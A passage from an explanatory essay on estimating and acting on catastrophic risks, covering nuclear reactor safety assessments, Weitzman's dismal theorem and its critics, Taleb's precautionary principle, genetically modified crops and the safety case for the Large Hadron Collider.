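The Rising Powers Initiative reports that other researchers found little or no learning when they analysed two other accident lists, one from the *Guardian* newspaper and one from the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

Reactor makers claim large improvements in safety. Raju quotes core-damage rates of about 1 in 1.4 million a year for the EPR, a French design, and 1 in 2 million for the AP1000, an American one. Using the world's accident record, he calculated a chance of about 5 in 10^24 that the true rate is as low as the EPR figure. Even after allowing for gradual improvement and counting Fukushima as one accident, he put the chance at about 1 in 100 billion.

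These tiny probabilities show that past reactors were not as safe as the makers' figures, but the makers had not claimed they were. Raju assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. The EPR's figure is about 740 times lower than the rate he observed, so his assumption nearly rules that figure out in advance. Operating experience cannot confirm the figure either, because by the rule of three that would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, or some 10,000 years for the 415 reactors now in operation.

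Raju's point about insurance is more persuasive. Indian officials put the risk at two Russian-designed reactors at 1 in 10 million a year. At that rate, insurance against the maximum legal payout of 25 billion rupees should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, roughly the value of the electricity a reactor generates in two seconds. Yet foreign suppliers have resisted even limited liability in India. They may fear that a court or government would ignore the legal limit, but Raju calculates that even insurance against losses a thousand times larger would be cheap if the safety figures were right.

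### Estimates for the whole world

*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (Ha-Duong and Journé, 2014) uses the international severity scale for nuclear accidents. It finds a 14% chance that five randomly chosen years contain an accident at level 7, the highest level, or about one such accident every 33 years. For accidents at level 4 or above, the chance is 67%. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) gives a similar figure based on past events, one major accident every 25 years for a fleet of 400 reactors, but one every 2,500 years according to risk assessments. Bizet and Lévêque's gap is a factor of 100 because they start from a predicted rate of 1 in a million per reactor per year, far below the study's 1 in 20,000.

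*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measures accidents by their cost, which lets it include 174 events, most of them much smaller than a core melt. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell substantially from the 1970s, to about one a year worldwide. But the costs since 1980 have a tail index of about 0.55, and Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the total damage. The average loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, but $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

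Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The estimate used the highest accident rate they considered and an even fatter tail for the largest losses, to allow for "dragon kings", a separate class of runaway accidents. They later lengthened the period to between 60 and 150 years. Their evidence for dragon kings comes from four large releases of radiation among only 15 data points. Still, their work draws attention to the amount of damage, which counts of core melts leave out. Most of these lists count Three Mile Island and Fukushima as one accident each, though Fukushima caused vastly more damage.

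### What the risk models got right

Before the Reactor Safety Study, engineers and regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe of the cooling system. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks were a greater danger, and Lewis's panel warned that regulators had not paid enough attention to them or to human error. Six months after that warning, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted because of a small leak that the operators misunderstood. The study had also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger. The NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988, and such a loss later led to the meltdowns at Fukushima.

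Robert Budnitz, who served on the panel, says that the study missed no important sequence of events and got the frequencies roughly right. His account differs from that of Benjamin and colleagues because the two describe the accidents at different levels of detail. The study included small leaks that operators fail to stop, but not the misleading control panel that made such a failure much more likely. A PRA can therefore be wrong in its total and still show engineers where a plant is weak, which is what they mostly use it for.

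Specialists have also told critics such as Wheatley and colleagues that the method itself is sound. They say that most studies are narrow, often covering only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, and that critics wrongly compare these partial figures with accidents of every kind. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but it does not help a government that wants to know the total risk.

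Analysts revise their models when accidents expose gaps. After Lewis's report and Three Mile Island, American researchers began new work on earthquakes, fires and human reliability. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, a 1990 NRC assessment of five plants gave an average core-damage rate of about 1 in 11,000, almost twice the 1975 figure. By 2008, after years of safety improvements, an industry institute put the American rate at about 1 in 50,000.

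Near misses let analysts test a model without waiting for a core to melt. In precursor analysis, they take a real incident, such as a power cut during which one cooling system failed, and use the PRA to calculate the chance that it would have led to a core melt. If these chances add up to 0.005 for all the incidents at 100 reactors in one year, the implied rate is about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The estimate from the shuttle's eroded O-rings was made in much the same way.

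The calculation starts from a real event, but the rest of it relies on the model. In the example with the two cooling systems, an analyst who learns that one has failed and assumes that failures are independent will give the other a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The true chance is about 1 in 10, because of the careless crew. Inspection records would reveal the problem, because inspectors would find both valves closed about once in 10,000 checks, while the model predicts once in 25 million.

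### Missing risks in other industries

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at how much unknown or underappreciated dangers add to risk in other fields. For rockets, they divided the total risk on early flights by the risk from known causes. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet family that includes Soyuz, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, about 5 for the shuttle, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was close to 1 for the American Delta because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of Thor, an earlier rocket that failed on five of its first ten launches.

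They estimated a ratio of about 3 for US Army equipment such as helicopters and radar, and about 6 for some hydro-mechanical devices. They suggest that planners of a new system should expect the missing risk to be from about one to nine times the known risk, depending on how new and complex the technology is and how much pressure there is to finish on time.

The agreement between industries is weaker than it looks because the estimates were made in different ways. The estimate for reactors comes from comparing a prediction with the accidents that followed, but for the older rockets and other machines the missing risk was inferred from how fast failure rates fell. The figures for Army equipment and hydro-mechanical devices also depend on the assumption that better technology accounts for a twofold improvement. Much larger errors are possible. Raju notes that Boeing expected the batteries of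 its 787 aircraft to give off smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate.

### Hazards with no accidents

For a hazard that has never caused an accident, multiplying the result of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) by five or ten is reasonable only if whatever makes the known routes to an accident safer also makes the routes the assessment missed safer. Benjamin and colleagues think it often does. The better control rooms that followed Three Mile Island, for example, help operators in many kinds of accident. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a measure aimed narrowly at one listed accident would not have this effect.

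Whether designers also reduced the risks missing from a model matters most when the predicted risk is very low. On their classification, accident routes missing from the Reactor Safety Study caused two core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 per 7,500. If the EPR's designers reduced the missing risks as much as the listed ones, the true rate might be four times the official figure, or about 1 per 350,000 reactor-years. If they reduced only the listed risks, it would still be about 1 per 7,500, and a hundred such reactors would have a core melt about every 75 years instead of every 3,500. The estimate from the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would be the same in both cases.

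Rocket engineers found most of the risks they had missed by losing rockets, and they fixed each new cause. As a result, the chance of losing a vehicle fell by half about every 40 flights in Benjamin and colleagues' data. People cannot learn that way about a disaster that nobody survives, so they depend much more on precursors and on tests of whether safety measures fail together. The 1975 reactor analysts at least had service records for pumps and valves. In a probabilistic risk assessment of a new kind of hazard, including advanced AI, analysts may have to guess the probabilities of even the failures they list.

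## How an unknown tail should affect decisions

Governments have to decide what to permit and what to pay for even though estimates of a catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of ten, as for reactors, or of many millions, as for wars. Taleb and the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman have both argued for caution. Taleb bases his argument on the arithmetic of ruin, and Weitzman bases his on the theory of how people value losses.

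### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. If the chance of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Gains in the good years do not offset this. Suppose a fund has a 99% chance each year of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its average growth is 8.9% a year, so after a century the average outcome is about 5,000 times the starting sum. But about 63% of such funds would be empty, and the whole average would come from the other 37%, which would have grown almost 14,000-fold.

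Someone who spreads money over thousands of separate funds can expect a return near the average, but someone with a single fund cannot. Humanity is in the second position because it has only one planet. After a thousand years the average would be enormous, but a given fund would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still holding any money.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". People who survive a small risk tend to take it again, and enough repetitions make ruin practically certain. This holds only if the risk recurs without shrinking. A single 1% risk leaves a 99% chance of survival, and a yearly risk that starts at 1% and halves every year leaves about a 98% chance of never being ruined. The arithmetic is therefore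 a strong reason to reduce a recurring risk, but a weaker reason to refuse a one-off risk no matter what we would give up. Cutting a recurring risk from 1% to 0.1% a year raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%.

### The precautionary principle of 2014

Under Taleb and colleagues' rule, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on the people who propose the action, not on those who oppose it.

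They restrict the rule to harm that is systemic, meaning that it spreads through the whole system, and that could end in irreversible ruin such as human extinction. For local harm, even severe harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Crossing a road is outside the rule because one pedestrian's death does not cause anyone else's. In cases outside the rule, precaution can still be one consideration among several. They note that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive.

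The rule overrides cost-benefit analysis within its domain. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding it up over its whole duration. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs every finite gain. Treating the harm as infinite is the weakest step in their argument, because humanity would not have lasted forever in any case. What it stands to lose is enormous but finite, and a small enough probability of losing it can be worth accepting. Read literally, the step would also forbid any alternative that carried some chance of ruin.

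If climate models are unreliable, the range of possible outcomes is wider in both directions, and the bad end matters more when ruin is possible. Distrust of the models is therefore a poor reason to do less about emissions, though people who distrust them often treat it as one.

Taleb and colleagues mostly exempt nuclear power from the rule. They accept that a meltdown can do great damage, but they think a cost-benefit analysis makes sense because researchers have studied the danger extensively and its scale is far smaller than global. A small amount of nuclear power may be acceptable to them if the threats stay local, but they would apply the rule to a very large amount. They also worry about waste that remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

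*The Precautionary Principle*, by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, applies its rule to genetically modified crops at any quantity, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody can then recall the genes. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas. By 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified, and corn is in many processed foods. In conventional breeding, by contrast, changes start locally, and a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. Taleb and his colleagues specify on their project page that they mean transgenic organisms, into which engineers have transferred genes, and not every altered plant.

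Fat tails alone do not determine how a risk should be classified. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took fat tails as seriously as Taleb does but thought genetically modified crops were much less worrying than climate change. He argued that natural selection has tested countless combinations of genes over millions of years, so a plant that people designed for their own convenience is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Both sides appeal to this long record, but they disagree about whether it applies to genes that engineers have moved between distant species, which is a question for biologists.

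### The dismal theorem

Weitzman wrote mainly about the cost of climate change. His "dismal theorem" is about what happens when we have to estimate the width of a distribution from limited data.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, after climate damage. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. Weitzman asked how much we should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the average of C^(−η) over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

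A fall in consumption is easier to measure as x = ln(1/C), which is 0.7 if consumption halves and 4.6 if it drops by 99%. The value of an extra unit of consumption is then e^(ηx), which grows exponentially with x. If x follows a bell curve with a known spread s, the chance of a fall of size x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2s²). This eventually shrinks much faster than e^(ηx) grows, so the average value of an extra unit is finite.

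In practice we do not know s and have to estimate it from n observations. Any set of observations is compatible with a range of spreads, so a forecaster has to average over all of them. A spread ten times the best estimate is very unlikely, but if it were correct, enormous falls would be common. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only like x^(−(n+k)), where k represents prior knowledge. The average now depends on

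e^(ηx) / x^(n+k)

For large enough x, an exponential outgrows any power of x, so the average is infinite. More data increases n, which moves the start of that growth to a larger x but never prevents it. Weitzman showed that this also happens with many other starting distributions, including some with a worst possible case, because the severity of that worst case is unknown.

With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the expression begins to grow only when x is about 5, which means that consumption has fallen by more than 99%. With n + k = 100, it begins to grow only when x is about 50, at which point everyone on Earth together would be consuming much less than a cent's worth of goods a year.

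### Replies to the theorem

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built the best-known economic model of climate change, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) used a simpler version to show what those conditions are.

One condition is that people would pay almost anything to avoid zero consumption. Suppose we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. The usual utility functions imply that we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

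The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. If 1/C follows a power law with tail index a, the average of C^(−η) is finite whenever a is greater than η. Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for all falls of more than about 15%, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

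With η = 2, both estimates give a finite average. But the estimate for the largest falls has a standard error of 0.75, so it is not clearly above 2, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country whose economy collapses can also get food and loans from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem does not include any policy. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, the damage they would do should not affect how much we spend on deflection. A decision depends on how much each option changes the tail, and an enormous expected loss does not show that a given measure would reduce it.

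In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck also argues that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to grow without limit. With a limit, even a fat tail gives a finite answer, and a thin-tailed forecast can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Figures in Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) illustrate this, although he was arguing for the other side. He fitted a power law and a bell curve to the same central estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If greenhouse gas concentrations settled at 800 parts per million, almost three times the preindustrial level, the power law would give a 38% chance of at least 5°C of warming and the bell curve 42%. For at least 10°C, the chances would be 4.8% and 0.64% respectively. The bell curve would therefore imply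 slightly more expected harm if all the harm came once warming reached 5°C, but the power law would imply more than seven times as much as the bell curve if the harm came only at 10°C.

Weitzman replied that infinity is "a side show". He agreed that nobody would give up all their consumption and that a cap on losses makes the result finite, but objected that the result then depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he pointed out that Nordhaus's models used the same kind of utility function, so their results were exposed to the same problem.

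An ordinary assumption can also hide a cap. According to the damage formula in Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming would cost 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman noted that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures. Anyone who uses it there is assuming from the start that warming can't cause a catastrophe.

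### How the cap determines the spending

Suppose a catastrophe has probability q and would reduce everyone's consumption to a fraction D of today's. If η is 2, the utility of consumption C is −1/C. The largest share of consumption w that is worth giving up to remove the risk completely satisfies

1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) + q/D

| Consumption left after the catastrophe | Most worth paying if q is 0.5% | Most worth paying if q is 0.05% |
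|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

Moving the cap from a 90% loss to a 99.9% loss raises the figure from 4.3% to 83%. In Weitzman's version, the cap depends on how much society values its own survival. Studies of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a value of about 100 times a year's consumption, which corresponds to the 1% row. He thought the value of civilisation should be much higher, and a factor of 1,000 gives his published figure of 83%. We could not determine the right factor from any record of past disasters, and the estimates of average pandemic deaths had a similar weakness.

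Pindyck also argued that climate change has to compete with other possible catastrophes for the same money. In the 1% row, removing three separate catastrophes with a 0.5% chance each is worth at most 60% of consumption, although removing any one of them alone would seem to justify spending 33%. The total is less than 99% because people who have already paid to prevent one catastrophe are poorer and value their remaining money more.

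Weitzman replied that other dangers, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, may each deserve a rough calculation, but that they are no reason to ignore the climate. That is fair, but we have to rank the dangers because budgets are limited, and ranking them requires at least rough probabilities. Weitzman made such a comparison himself, guessing that there was a 1% chance of warming by more than 20°C within about two centuries and that a very large asteroid impact in the same period was about 10,000 times less likely. Astronomers can base an estimate of the asteroid risk on counts of asteroids, but Weitzman called his climate figure extremely crude.

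His advice on how to act when experts disagree was better supported. Suppose one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is essential, another says it is a waste of money, and both seem equally credible. The possible loss of the house is a reason to lean towards buying the insurance. The theorem supports this lean, but it does not determine how much to spend.

### Measures that need no probability

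In his 2020 book, Taleb argues that people can have little doubt about what to do even when they understand little about the world. A pilot who learns that a plane is defective can refuse to fly it without calculating the chance of a crash. Several measures similarly limit the worst loss, whatever its probability. Their costs are usually easier to estimate than their benefits.

**Limits on exposure.** An investor who divides money equally among ten assets loses at most 10% if one becomes worthless. If the best asset earns 10% a year and the average is 6%, the investor gives up four percentage points a year by not putting everything in the best one. Taleb and colleagues recommend the same approach to pollution. Small amounts of many pollutants are safer than a large amount of one because harm often grows faster than the dose, just as one fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten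 falls from one metre. The method fails if a single cause can set off several harms at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

**Separation.** The owner of the 200 chemical tanks described earlier could divide them into ten groups with wide firebreaks between them. A fire would then destroy 20 tanks instead of 200, whether fires came once a century or once a millennium. The owner would have to pay for more land and longer pipes. Separating countries can have more serious drawbacks, because a closed border that keeps out a disease may also keep out food and medicine.

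**Reversibility.** Waiting to see how bad a problem becomes is sensible if we can undo the damage. Weitzman contrasts sulphur dioxide, which soon leaves the air, with carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails* describes related work on the ocean, which warms so slowly that the timing of extreme temperatures matters as well as their size. Acting early can also be hard to reverse, because money spent on clean power stations is difficult to recover if they turn out to be unnecessary.

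**Insurance.** Homeowners buy fire insurance because they can afford the premium but not the loss of the house. The insurer needs an estimate of the risk and must still be able to pay after the fire. A global catastrophe would leave nobody unaffected who could pay for the damage. When people call a carbon tax an "insurance policy", as the Cato Institute's *Pricing Carbon When We Don't Know the Right Price* does, they mean paying to make the disaster less likely. The right size for the tax still depends on the disputed tail. A high estimate of the harm from emissions, at $100 or $200 per ton of carbon dioxide, could mean a tax of as much as $2 on a gallon of gasoline.

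Taleb and colleagues disagree with Weitzman about adding new safeguards. Taleb and colleagues want to remove whatever creates the threat, because a new intervention can introduce systemic risks. Weitzman wanted serious research into geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, as an emergency measure in case warming ran out of control. He also thought people should compare the tail of any proposed solution with the tail of the problem, which is a good test for both approaches.

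Nobody can limit, separate and insure everything, so even these measures require some judgement about which dangers are real. We only have to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to justify the cost of preventing it, which can be much rougher than estimating that chance. By the formula above, giving up 1% of consumption to remove a catastrophe that would destroy 99% of it is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would destroy only 90%, the break-even chance is about 1 in 900. This judgement is often possible when estimates differ by a factor of ten, but much harder when they differ by a factor of millions, as estimates of extinction through war do.

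## Whether the argument applies to every new technology

The objection that the argument proves too much is strongest for new technologies, which all start without a record. If the lack of a record and an imaginable disaster were enough to forbid a technology, nobody could have introduced vaccines, electricity or the printing press. The argument would forbid even new safeguards, because they also start without a record and may go badly wrong.

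### Sunstein's criticism

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can force small water companies to close, and their customers may then dig wells whose water contains even more arsenic. The expense of regulation may also cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites, without vouching for it, an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, which would mean about 28 deaths from a rule that costs $200 million.

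Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They notice what a new technology might take from them more readily than what they would lose without it. Sunstein (2005) adds in *Laws of Fear* that different cultures focus on very different risks, often because of social pressure.

Taleb and colleagues replied that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. This answers most of the examples, such as arsenic and slow drug approval, which kill limited numbers of people and could not end humanity. They dismiss the Loch Ness monster on the same grounds because, although nobody can prove that it does not exist, it could only harm people at Loch Ness.

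The reply does not help when both options carry some chance of ruin, as they might if the alternative to a new energy source is more global warming. The rule treats any chance of ruin as infinitely bad, so it can't rank a 1 in 100 chance against a 1 in a trillion chance. Ranking them requires comparing the probabilities, which is much of what Sunstein asked for.

Antibiotics are a harder case for the rule. Taleb and colleagues exempt them "provided the scale remains limited to the local", but doctors use antibiotics worldwide, and resistant bacteria cross borders. A strict reading of the rule would have required near-certainty about penicillin's global effects before anyone could use it widely. Many people would have died without the drug in the meantime, so the rule needs a further test of which worldwide effects could plausibly end in ruin.

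Very large stakes cause a related problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger offers a passer-by an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for a wallet today. However unlikely he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the same worry about disasters does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That answer works only if there are good reasons for those probabilities, since a mugger can also claim to be very likely to pay.

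### Genetically modified crops

Defenders of genetically modified crops pointed out that potatoes and tomatoes had spread through Europe without an ecological disaster. In their 2014 warning about the crops, Taleb and colleagues answered that people had developed those plants slowly and locally, and that the last player's survival does not show that Russian roulette is safe. They wrote that changes to a whole system "require a very long history" before a lack of harm counts as evidence of safety.

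The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviewed two decades of evidence. It found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It also acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

Part of the evidence came from comparing North America with western Europe, where people eat much less food from biotech crops. According to Food Business News, cancer rates had changed in similar ways in both places, and the data showed no link between the crops and obesity, type 2 diabetes or kidney disease. ISAAA's *U.S. National Academies Find Biotech Crops Not Harmful to Human Health*, a summary by a group that promotes the crops, adds that insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant varieties had not reduced the overall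 diversity of plants and insects.

How strong this record is as evidence depends on the harm. For illness, each person who eats the crops is a separate trial. A harm that struck one in 1,000 people would have caused more than 300,000 cases in North America. Doctors would probably have noticed that many cases of a rare disease, but they could have missed the same number of extra cases of common cancers spread over thirty years. The record is therefore strong evidence against common or striking harms to health, and weaker evidence against subtle ones.

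Farmers began growing the crops commercially in 1996, so there are only about thirty years of data on whether they cause a single worldwide catastrophe. By the rule of three, thirty years without a catastrophe exclude only a risk above about 10% a year. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would still be a 97% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Taleb and colleagues are right that the absence of ruin so far proves very little.

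However, the harm they describe would have to spread, so people could look for its early stages. Modified genes that damaged wild plants would presumably do so in some places before others. If researchers looked carefully for such local damage and found none, that would be better evidence of safety than the fact that the world's food supply has not collapsed. It would not be conclusive, because a slow effect could stay hidden for decades. Pests and weeds have evolved resistance to some of the crops' traits, which shows that widespread planting can have effects that spread. But they also evolve resistance to ordinary pesticides, so this is little evidence of a danger specific to moving genes between species.

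Taleb and colleagues do accept a record without catastrophe as evidence of safety in other cases. They reject the suggestion that scratching a nose might end life on Earth, as a butterfly's wings might cause a hurricane, because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. If trillions of trials are enough and thirty years of genetically modified crops are not, they should be able to say roughly how much evidence about the crops would be enough, but they give no figure.

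Taleb and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss the harm that a ban on genetically modified crops might do. Supporters hope that "golden rice", which engineers modified to supply vitamin A, will help poor people whose diets lack it. Taleb and colleagues reply that there are other ways to provide the vitamin, and compare using famine to argue for the crops with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison assumes that the crops carry a real risk of catastrophe. Suppose a ban caused 10,000 deaths a year for thirty years. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the ban would still save more lives than it took, on average, if the crops had more than about a 1 in 27,000 chance of killing everyone over the same period. Counting future generations would justify the ban at a much lower chance. But supporters of the ban would still have to argue that the chance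 was that high, and showing that genes can spread is not enough.

### The collider and the stars

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), opponents took legal action in several places, including Switzerland, Germany and Hawaii, but failed to stop it.

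No laboratory had run such an experiment, but similar collisions occur in nature when cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the atmosphere with at least as much energy as the collider's protons. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's own assessment, estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 such rays had hit the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the collider's two main detectors over its planned lifetime. The equivalent of about 100,000 collider programmes had therefore already occurred naturally on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe.

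The Earth's record alone would offer little reassurance. By the rule of three, 100,000 programmes without a disaster rule out only risks above 3 in 100,000 per programme. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk of that size would mean about 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun's record lowers that figure to about 20, and the stars' record lowers it to almost zero.

But cosmic rays and collider beams differ in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies onward at nearly the speed of light. The collider's beams meet head-on, so they could create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Cosmic rays might have sent many dangerous black holes through the Earth without any of them stopping, and in that case the planet's survival would be little evidence that the collider is safe.

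Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They assumed for the sake of argument that any such black hole would be stable, although physicists expect it to evaporate almost instantly. Most of these black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would slow them to a stop. Neutral ones would pass through both.

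Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs, dead stars with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth. These are dense enough to stop the neutral black holes that could grow quickly on Earth. Even on unfavourable assumptions about cosmic rays, a suitable white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 of these black holes in ten million years. The black holes would then consume the star in 80 million years at most. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs. Some are only about 100 million years old, which leaves little margin in the slowest case, but four are about a billion years old or more.

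The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. The number and size of those dimensions determine how fast the black holes would grow. In the scenarios that we cannot test by observing white dwarfs, a black hole would take around 100 billion years to threaten the Earth, long after the Sun had died. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provided a further check.

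The stars are better evidence of the collider's safety than its own first years of operation. *The Black Hole Case* points out that a black hole could gain mass slowly, so a successful start would not show that the collider is safe. The white dwarfs have existed long enough for even a slow process to finish.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Using the stars as evidence requires a long chain of physics, and any link might be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

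P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

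A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. One safety analysis of an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk the analysis reported.

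Two of their examples of error are now doubtful. They attribute the unexpected yield of the Castle Bravo bomb to lithium-7, but later calculations contradict this. They also say that the earlier collider ran for five years on a safety report that was flawed because it left out the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, leaving it out was not a flaw. Neither problem damages their general argument that careful people make mistakes.

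The formula makes extremely small figures hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster. The physics may imply such a figure, but nobody can be that sure that the physics is right, or even that the number was copied correctly.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the new collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

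The support for a low figure was stronger than that suggests, because a flaw in one part of the analysis would leave the others intact. Physics that stopped black holes from evaporating would probably also stop them from losing their charge, and then the Earth and the Sun would have caught them long ago. If evaporation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument about charge then had a 1 in 10 chance of failing too, and the evidence from dense stars had a 1 in 100 chance of failing if the first two failed, all three would fail together one time in a million. If disaster then had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the overall risk would be one in a billion, or 6.5 expected deaths. These figures are only illustrative, but Ord and colleagues agree that several arguments together are much safer than one.

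### Whether this proves too much as well

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any attempted proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if we don't drop the pencil as if we do, so the two risks cancel out.

Another answer follows from the formula. If a flawed argument gives us no information, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is q, the chance we assigned before reading the argument. The second term is then q × P(not A), which is always smaller than q. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can reduce our estimate by at most a factor of 1,000, but its possible flaws give us no reason to suspect a danger we did not already suspect. For the pencil, q was already negligible. Ord and colleagues' method therefore limits how much reassurance we can take from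 a single safety report. It gives no grounds for forbidding a technology unless someone has reason to think q is substantial.

### What separates serious cases from arbitrary ones

The pencil example shows why a claim of danger needs a stated mechanism. Without one, we have no reason to think acting is more dangerous than not acting.

For the argument to apply, the harm must also be irreversible and able to spread or grow, as in Taleb and colleagues' rule. A medicine that injures patients one at a time can do terrible damage, but doctors will usually notice and stop prescribing it.

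It also matters whether the same process has already occurred in nature. If it has, as with most of the collider's collisions, we have frequency data and can apply the rule of three. The natural events must match the new ones in the features that affect the risk, which is why the speed of the black holes required so much work.

Finally, people who warn of the danger should be able to name observations that would lower their estimate of it, because no evidence can count for or against a claim that fits every possible observation equally well. For the collider, the existence of old white dwarfs was such an observation.

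| Case | Mechanism for ruin | Spreads or grows | Irreversible | Natural precedent | What would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a pencil | None | No | No | Countless falling objects | Already negligible |
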